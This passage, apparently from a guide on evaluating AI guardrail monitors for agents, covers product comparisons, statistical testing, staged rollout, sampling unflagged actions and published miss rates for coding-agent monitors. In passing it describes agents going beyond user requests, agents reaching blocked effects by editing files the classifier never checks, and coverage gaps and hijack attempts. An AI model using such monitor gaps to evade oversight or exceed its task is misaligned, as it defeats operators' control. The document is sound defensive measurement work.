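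The scoring in this comparison also favours AgentTrust. For 98 of the 630 actions, the correct verdict was "warn", and the published percentages imply that NeMo Guardrails and the text patterns got none of these right. A product that could only allow or block would score at most 84%. Yang also added rules to AgentTrust after seeing what it missed on these scenarios, an advantage the rivals didn't have. Even with these advantages, AgentTrust let through 22 dangerous actions, compared with 6 for DeepSeek-V3 on its own, so the claim that AgentTrust "dominates on every dimension" is wrong.

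### One policy and one false positive rate

To compare products fairly, the online shop first has to match each product's categories to the shop's rules. For example, Guardian G might report a wrong-account refund as an "unauthorised transaction", while Guardian H reports it as a "goal deviation". Before the test, the tester lists which categories count as a catch for each row of the requirements table and asks the vendors to check the list. If a product has no category for a rule, its misses on that rule still count, but the tester should explain in the report why they happened.

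A comparison must use the same answer key for every product. Kumar, who works for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, gave each product its own key because vendors may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. Two products could then give opposite verdicts on the same prompt and both be marked correct.

The test cases shouldn't come from a model closely related to one of the products either. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful texts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase those texts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other product's score changed much.

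The protocol in the previous section sets every product's threshold to give the same false positive rate, but many products have only a few settings, or none. The tester can instead adjust the flexible products to match the false positive rate of the fixed one. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's paper, uses this method to compare the vendor's product with Lakera Guard. On each dataset, it sets the product's threshold to match the false positive rate that Lakera published, or 1% where Lakera published none. This is better than comparing scores at unrelated thresholds, but it doesn't quite match real use, because a customer has to choose one threshold for all traffic.

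Vendors sometimes call a comparison matched when it isn't. NeuralTrust claims to beat Bedrock by 18 percentage points "at matched false-positive rates", but its rate is 2.3% and Bedrock's is 0.0%. On the test's 10,800 harmless prompts, that means about 250 false alarms for NeuralTrust and at most five for Bedrock. Even NeuralTrust's strictest published setting has a rate of 2.1%. Some of its lead would probably disappear if the rates matched. The company also acknowledges that it built the test around its own categories.

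After the sealed test, the report should give each product's actual false positive rate divided by the target rate, a ratio that *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses. With 10,500 permitted actions and a target of 0.1%, 9 false alarms give a ratio of 0.86 and 12 give 1.14. Both are close enough to the target. The same paper studies how a fixed threshold performs after the underlying model changes, and counts the threshold as damaged if the false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. The shop could use those limits to decide when an updated product needs a new threshold and a new comparison.

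### Counting only the disagreements

Suppose Guardians G and H both run at a false positive rate of about 0.1% and judge the same 400 sealed violations:

| | H catches | H misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G catches | 330 | 14 | 344 (86%) |
| G misses | 30 | 26 | 56 |
| Total | 360 (90%) | 40 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 44 violations that one product catches and the other misses, because the 330 that both catch and the 26 that both miss give no evidence about which is better. If the products were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur about 2% of the time. H is therefore probably better. Its catch rate is 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points.

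A test that treated the two results as coming from separate sets of 400 violations would put that probability at 8%, and the shop might conclude there was no real difference. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares several prompts on the same documents, rejects this kind of test when the cases are shared because it is invalid and less able to detect differences.

Products with the same detection rate can therefore get different results when tested against the leader. In *BELLS-O*, PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B both detected 92.9% of harmful requests, and the leader detected 94.9%. The leader's advantage was statistically significant over PolyGuard-Qwen but not over Ministral 3B. Compared with PolyGuard-Qwen, Ministral 3B probably caught more of the requests the leader missed and missed more of those the leader caught, which makes the same 2-point gap weaker evidence of a real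 difference.

Sometimes the disagreements all go one way. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested tools that look for exposed passwords and keys in web applications. SecretSifter found 80 credentials that TruffleHog missed, and TruffleHog found none that SecretSifter missed. That result is clear without a statistical test, but most comparisons are closer. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) compared two memory systems for agents and found a 10-to-7 split, which could easily be due to chance. With only 17 disagreements, the split would have had to be at least 13 to 4 to be significant, so "no significant difference" may just mean that the test was too small.

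Comparing more products makes it more likely that at least one pair will appear to differ by chance. Three products make three pairs, and ten make 45. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the usual 5% limit by the number of pairs. Adding a third product, Guardian J, would lower the limit to 1.7%, so the 2% result for G and H would no longer be statistically significant. The Holm correction misses fewer real differences. For three pairs, it compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by three, the next with 5% divided by two and the last with 5%, stopping at the first failure. If J is clearly worse than both G and H, those two pairs pass first, and the 2% result for G and H is then compared with 5% and is significant.

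McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. If several of the 400 violations come from copies of the same run, the tester should resample whole runs, as described earlier for confidence intervals, and calculate the difference between G and H each time.

A statistically significant difference between two products doesn't show that the comparison was fair. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare a guard model that sorts text into 22 classes with one that only separates attacks from everything else, and warns that this is "not a comparison between equals". The comparison also uses results from version 1.3 of the 22-class model, although the paper is about version 1.4.

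### Results by category

An overall lead can hide a weakness that matters to a particular buyer. In NeuralTrust's test, its product detected 92% of toxic text, against 88% for Bedrock and 84% for Azure. But for hate against particular groups, Azure detected 98%, Bedrock 97% and NeuralTrust 94%. The shop should therefore publish a detection rate for each row of its requirements table, along with the number of cases. With 400 violations spread evenly over six rows, each row has only about 67, so a difference of a few points in one row could be due to chance.

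The best product can also depend on the language. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, found that Cisco AI Defense had the highest F1 score, 0.845, on 80,000 Dutch-language prompts. If the shop opens in the Netherlands, it has a reason to add Cisco to its shortlist, but it would still need to run its own test.

The tester can then drop any product that another one beats on every criterion. On GuardionAI's leaderboard, Azure has better detection, fewer false positives and less delay than Google, so a buyer who trusted those figures could drop Google without deciding how much each criterion matters. Before dropping a product, the tester should check that the differences are larger than chance would explain and that the losing product isn't the best in some important category.

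The result depends on which criteria the tester includes. *StepShield* calls its detector with 23 rule categories "strictly dominated on all metrics", but those metrics cover only detection, false alarms and timing. If price and speed counted too, a set of rules that needs no language model might stay on the list.

Prices can also change with the way a company runs the product. These are the three leaders for harmful requests in *BELLS-O*, which tests chat messages and not agents:

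| | Detection | False positives | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |

If each prompt runs separately, all three stay on the list because the slower ones are cheaper. If the buyer runs Qwen3Guard on its own hardware and processes many prompts at once, the cost falls to $0.004, and Qwen3Guard has the best figure in every column.

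### A single score or a profile

When several products remain, the shop can combine the criteria into a weighted score or look at them side by side. In this invented example, each guardian is best at something:

| | Violations stopped | Blocked tasks that the agent still completed | Incident questions answered correctly from the audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian G | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Guardian H | 80% | 85% | 60% |
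| Guardian J | 75% | 60% | 95% |

The winner depends on the weights:

| Weights, in the same order | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | **78** | 77 | 76 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 62 | **79** | 70 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 70 | 69 | **84** |

A weighted score also lets a product make up for missed violations with good records. If the shop needs a guardian that stops at least 80% of violations, it should reject J, whatever J's total score. *AgentShield Benchmark* limits this kind of compensation by using a geometric mean, under which 90 in every category beats a mixture of 100 and 50. But its penalty for false positives may not suit the buyer. The formula subtracts about 16 points for a false positive rate of 50%, but only 0.1 points for a rate of 1%. At 200,000 actions a day, a 1% rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms for the shop's staff to review.

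Waibl and colleagues keep detection, false positives, delay and cost separate because buyers have different needs. The main argument for combining them into a single score is that somebody has to choose one product, and separate results make it easy to favour the one they already like.

A public test should publish the profile, because its readers will have different costs. The shop can calculate a score for its own decision with the minimum marks and weights it set before the test, and then vary the weights a little. G's one-point lead in the first row disappears if the shop moves five points of weight from detection to completed tasks, so the shop should treat G and H as tied and decide on price or ease of integration. Where possible, expected cost per day is a better score than points, because people can check whether €80 is a realistic loss for a wrong refund but not whether an audit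 record deserves a weight of 20.

### Products that only observe

Some guardians only report violations, so comparing them with products that block requires separate results for detection and prevention. To compare detection, the tester replays the same runs and records every alert from the report-only product and every block the other product would have made. To compare prevention, the tester checks what reached the receiving systems. A report-only product prevents nothing by itself, but its alerts may help the company recover some of the loss.

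Suppose an agent attempts 100 wrong-account refunds of €80 each. The blocking product stops 80 of them, so the shop loses €1,600. The observing product reports 95, and the bank returns half of those payments, so the shop loses €4,200. To match the blocking product, the observing product would need the bank to return 84% of the reported payments. If the agent discloses customer data instead, the shop can recover almost none of it.

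A false alarm from an observing product doesn't delay anyone, so with the costs used earlier, it costs the shop €3 for review instead of €5 for review and delay. For the same money, the observing product can raise two-thirds more false alarms, so it can run at a more sensitive threshold. The tester should report the observing product's detection rate both at the common false positive rate and at the setting the shop would use.

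Testers also need a rule for scoring responses between observing and blocking. Yang counts "warn" on a dangerous action as a miss, because the action still goes ahead, and "warn" on a safe action as a false alarm. This is sensible for measuring prevention, but it would make a product that only warns look useless, so the tester should also report how many dangerous actions led to any alert. A product that removes sensitive text should pass only if it removes the right text and the rest of the message still arrives. Kumar's personal data test recorded only whether the product triggered, although the product was running in a mode that removes text.

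The shop may also want both a blocking product and an observing one if the observing one catches many violations that the blocking one misses. A table of the cases where the two disagree will show how many.

### What analyst reports add

Comparative tests often leave out products that a buyer should consider. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* identified 13 security tools but tested only seven, because many vendors of proprietary tools didn't take part. GuardionAI's leaderboard lists eight products and gives scores for four. An analyst report such as Gartner's Market Guide can help a buyer find the missing products and learn where each sits in the system and which agent platforms it supports.

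Analysts may also know things that testing products on sealed cases can't reveal, such as whether a vendor has enough money to survive, how well it supports its customers and what it plans to build. These matter to a shop that will depend on a guardian for years. But an analyst's rating combines them with product features using the analyst's own weights, so the shop should use analysts' reports to decide which vendors to invite and what to ask them, then compare the products on its own cases.

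## Measuring the guardian in live use

Even a guardian that passes the sealed test has been tested only on cases that somebody chose. In live use, nobody knows in advance which actions are violations, and a wrong verdict can delay a real customer. The shop should therefore gradually expand the guardian's authority to act on its verdicts, and have people read some of the actions it passed as well as those it flagged.

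### Record first, then block, then widen

| Stage | What the guardian does | What the shop measures | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Judges every action but blocks nothing | Alerts per day, the share that are real, violations among unflagged actions, late verdicts | More alerts than reviewers can read, or a route that produces no verdicts |
| 2. Block the worst | Blocks wrong-account refunds, leaks of customer data and changes to the case log | The same, plus permitted actions held, time until release and tasks completed | A blocked action that takes effect anyway, or a clear drop in completed tasks |
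| 3. Widen | Enforces one more rule at a time, ending with late refunds | The same, separately for each new rule | The same limits, or a growing backlog of held actions |

Some products have this sequence built in. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting for Amazon's agent gateway that applies a policy to every request and logs the result without enforcing it. The software also counts "decision flips", which are requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. An administrator can switch the policy to enforcement once the results look right, and switch it back if they later look wrong.

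AWS correctly treats a sustained count of zero flips as a sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic, but a rule that never matches anything also produces zero flips. If the whole policy engine is left in log-only mode, it enforces nothing, not even policies marked "active". After each switch, the shop should send one forbidden refund to a dummy account and check that it fails.

In the second stage, the shop can enforce the rules in a random 5% of conversations and only record verdicts in the rest. Suppose it has 10,000 conversations a day and the agent completes 80% of them successfully. After five days the enforced group contains 2,500 conversations, which is enough to detect a drop of two or three percentage points but not half a point. The vendor guide *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026) similarly advises checking false positives and delay in monitor mode,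 then starting enforcement at the smallest useful scope.

A company can also extend a guardian to one customer group at a time. Anthropic first released auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's tool calls, as a research preview on one plan. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans but left it optional for large companies. It later became the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

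### Why alerts can't give the detection rate

Suppose the guardian judges 1,000,000 actions, about five days of the shop's traffic. It flags 2,000, and reviewers find that 600 of those are real violations. Its precision is 30%, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody has reviewed the other 998,000 actions. The rate would be 100% if those actions contain no violations, but only 10% if they contain 5,400.

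To find out, the shop draws 3,000 of the unflagged actions at random and has people label them. They find three violations:

1. The rate among unflagged actions is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%.
2. Applied to 998,000 actions, that makes about 1,000 missed violations.
3. The detection rate is 600 ÷ (600 + 1,000), or about 38%.

Three is a small number, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the missed violations runs from about 200 to 2,900, which means the detection rate could be anywhere from 17% to 74%. Still, even 74% would worry a buyer whose vendor advertised 95%, and the shop couldn't have learned from 2,000 alerts that the rate was likely so low.

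A low estimate is a reason to keep the other controls, such as a supervisor's approval for large refunds. Blocking is still worth using, since stopping 600 violations is better than stopping none.

### Reading more of the borderline cases

A guardian that misses a violation has often given it a score just below the threshold. If the shop stores the scores, it can read a larger share of those actions and a smaller share of the rest. Here it splits the same 3,000 reviews between two bands:

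| Score | Unflagged actions | Reviewed | Violations found | Each one found stands for | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 20,000 | 500 | 24 | 40 | 960 |
| Low | 978,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 391 | 0 |

The estimate is again about 38%, but the interval is narrower. The borderline band probably contains between 620 and 1,410 violations, and the low band at most 1,440. Adding the lower limits, and then the upper limits, gives a cautious range of 17% to 49% for the detection rate.

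The extra borderline reviews lowered the top of the range but did not raise the bottom, which depends on the 978,000 low-scoring actions. To raise the bottom, the shop has to review more of those actions. If it reviewed 10,000 and still found no violations, the range would be 25% to 49%. A single violation among the original 2,500 would have lowered the estimate to 31%.

Someone who ignored the weights and pooled the two bands would count 24 violations in 3,000 actions, and would wrongly conclude that the guardian had missed about 8,000 violations and had a detection rate of 7%.

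*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this kind of sample to check a classifier that sorts the security rules developers write for Claude Code. Two annotators labelled 60 items from each of the classifier's three groups. Each labelled item represented 63 others in the largest group and about two in the smallest. On one of the study's measures, recall was 67%, with an interval from 52% to 87%, so even 180 carefully labelled items gave only a rough estimate.

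AWS also suggests sampling by score for customers without labelled data. Its example bands are 0.8 to 1.0, 0.4 to 0.7, and 0 to 0.2. An organization that wants a detection rate also needs to sample the scores between these bands. It should check that its product stores scores for actions below the threshold, since a log of matches alone would leave none of those actions to sample.

Reviewers don't need to sample cases for rules that a script can check. For example, a script can compare every refund's destination with the payment record and count the misses exactly. Reviewers can then focus on rules that require reading, such as the one on disclosing customers' data.

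### How much reviewers can read

At three minutes per action, a reviewer with six working hours a day can review 120 actions, and four reviewers can review 480. The guardian in the example raises 400 alerts a day, which leaves time for 80 unflagged actions a day, so the sample of 3,000 would take 38 days. The shop can spread the sample over that period, as long as it compares the misses with the alerts from the same 38 days.

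A team working this close to its limit recovers slowly from a spike in alerts. If a faulty update doubles a day's alerts to 800, 320 remain unread that evening. At 80 spare reviews a day, the team needs four more days to clear them, and sampling stops until it does. The shop should decide beforehand which alerts can wait and how large the backlog must get before it returns a rule to record-only mode.

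OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). That is about seven alerts a day, few enough to investigate properly. Runs that raised no alert may still have involved risky conduct.

### Planted cases

A quicker way to measure the guardian's detection rate is to plant violations in live traffic and count how many it flags. A script might send 200 forbidden refunds a month to dummy accounts, by the same route as real refunds. If the guardian flags 180 and reviewers uphold 144 of those flags, the guardian and reviewers together stop 72% of the planted violations. Planting violations is the only routine way to measure the reviewers along with the software, and it also reveals when the guardian has stopped working without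 anyone noticing.

Catch rates on planted violations are easy to misread. If a guardian catches 90% of planted improper refunds, but the estimate from sampled live actions has an upper limit of 74%, the planted refunds are probably too easy to detect. The best planted violations copy those that reviewers found among actions the guardian hadn't flagged.

They can also do damage:

- A planted action may take effect. Dummy accounts have to be dummies in every connected system, including the bank's.
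- Staff may respond as if it were real, for instance by freezing an account or waking an engineer. One person on duty should know the full list and be able to call off a response.
- Reviewers who learn to recognise the planted cases will be careful with those only. Worse, they may dismiss a real attack as another test.
- Planted cases distort the live figures. In the example above, 180 planted catches would raise precision from 30% to 36% if nobody removed them from the count.

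Many of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from deliberate internal attacks on the system, so the total is a poor measure of how often the company's agents misbehave unprompted.

### What overrides can and can't tell you

When a reviewer releases an action that the guardian held, or upholds the hold, that decision can be used to label the hold as a false alarm or a catch, with no extra labeling work. Some of these labels will be wrong, because reviewers sometimes release actions that should have stayed blocked and sometimes, though not equally often, uphold holds on actions that were fine.

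Suppose 120 of the day's 400 alerts are real. Tired reviewers wrongly release 30% of the real alerts (36) and wrongly uphold 2% of the 280 false alarms (6). They uphold 90 alerts in total, so the guardian's precision appears to be 22.5% when it is really 30%. A team that raised the alert threshold because of this figure would be adjusting the guardian for its reviewers' mistakes.

There is good evidence that people approve too many requests. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and the software once replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose, so a shop's fraud team would probably do better, though its members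 may tire in the same way.

The override log also misses some of the guardian's errors. If the agent finds another route after a wrong block, nobody complains and no override is logged. A missed violation never reaches a reviewer. To check the reviewers' own decisions, the shop can have a second person judge perhaps 100 releases and 100 upheld alerts each month without seeing the first decision.

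### What developers have published

The most complete public figures on guardians in live use are for coding agents. Anthropic has published several tests of auto mode, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the first independent test. OpenAI has a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own results. Another monitor has Claude assess each conversation for misuse after replying, as described in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

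| Monitor | Cases | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% | Self-reported |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | – | Self-reported |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – | Self-reported |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | – | Self-reported |
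| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after changes | – | Commissioned by Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 253 actions from 128 ambiguous requests | 81% | 32% of those the classifier saw | Independent |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of going beyond the request | 9.7% | – | Self-reported |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Tens of millions of runs | Not measured | Not reported | Self-reported |
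| Claude's self-assessment | Conversations that a costlier classifier flagged | 22% | 1% | Self-reported |

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the most relevant one to ordinary use. It is based on 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A company planting its own test cases could copy that pattern, for example by including a supervisor's approval for a different refund.

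As Ji and colleagues point out, their 81% doesn't refute the 17%, because they wrote requests that left the scope or risk of a task unclear, and such requests are much rarer in normal work. Their finding about coverage is more transferable. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents got the same effect by editing files. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the April result may not describe the current version.

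Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without a guardian, such attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

Anthropic also had a model grade live sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so they don't show which mode has more serious harm overall. For example, if the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be more common in auto mode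 (0.096% of all auto mode sessions against 0.063% of all manual ones). Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work.

One customer, Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions include a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, and it may be, but false positives alone could produce the same rate. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 checked calls has about a 10% chance of a denial even if the agent does nothing wrong.

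OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it judged in a sample of internal traffic. This rate is only a rough guide to false alarms, because the requests used for comparison were ones users had approved, and users approve nearly everything. Dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic for measuring misses, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. Auto-review checks only actions for which the agent requests permission to leave the sandbox, about 7% of the total in their illustration.

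OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how much its internal monitor misses on real traffic, Tarre reports. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It covered more than 99.9% of coding traffic in March, but that figure excludes research workloads like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

The 78% detection rate behind the last row of the table has a similar limit, since it measures agreement with another classifier. If that classifier found only 60% of harmful conversations and the self-assessment caught none of the rest, the true detection rate would be 47%.

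### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New guardian model, prompt or threshold | The sealed cases, and a replay of recent traffic through both versions |
| New supervised agent | The record-only stage, because old logs contain only the old agent's mistakes |
| New tool | The inventory test, plus labelled cases for that tool. Until then, a person approves its calls |
| Changed policy | Relabelling of the affected cases, then record-only mode for the new rule |

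Replaying stored traffic takes little effort. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, for example, suggests analysing saved sessions before changing a policy. The total number of alerts is a poor summary of the result because it can hide large changes in which actions are flagged. Suppose the old version flagged 2,000 of the shop's million actions and the new one flags 2,100. The new version could have dropped 500 of the old alerts and added 600. If 200 of the dropped alerts were real violations and only 90 of the added ones are, the update catches 110 fewer violations even though it raises more alerts. Reviewers can find this by reading only the 1,100 actions on which the versions disagree.

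The monitoring company Datadog routinely makes such comparisons for AI Guard, which checks its agents' prompts, outputs and tool calls. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* (Mola, Guo and Potts) explains that every change to a rule, model or prompt triggers a test on simulated attacks and anonymised real traffic. The engineer sees the differences before the change goes live. One test revealed that AI Guard had blocked a request for maths help because it mistook Python code in the answer for an attack. The team fixed this without lowering recall, but it doesn't publish error rates or the number of cases, so readers can't judge how well AI Guard works.

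Mola and colleagues also add anomalies from live use to the test set. This keeps the set current but leaves out violations that no check detects, so the shop should also add the missed violations it finds in its random samples. It should keep a core of cases unchanged, because otherwise a falling score might only mean that the test has become harder.

Replaying the same few hundred labelled cases every day will usually reveal an unannounced update. A sudden change in the alert rate may also reveal one, but a drop from 400 alerts a day to 250 could mean either that the agents are behaving better or that the guardian is missing more. The shop can tell which by sampling unflagged actions again.
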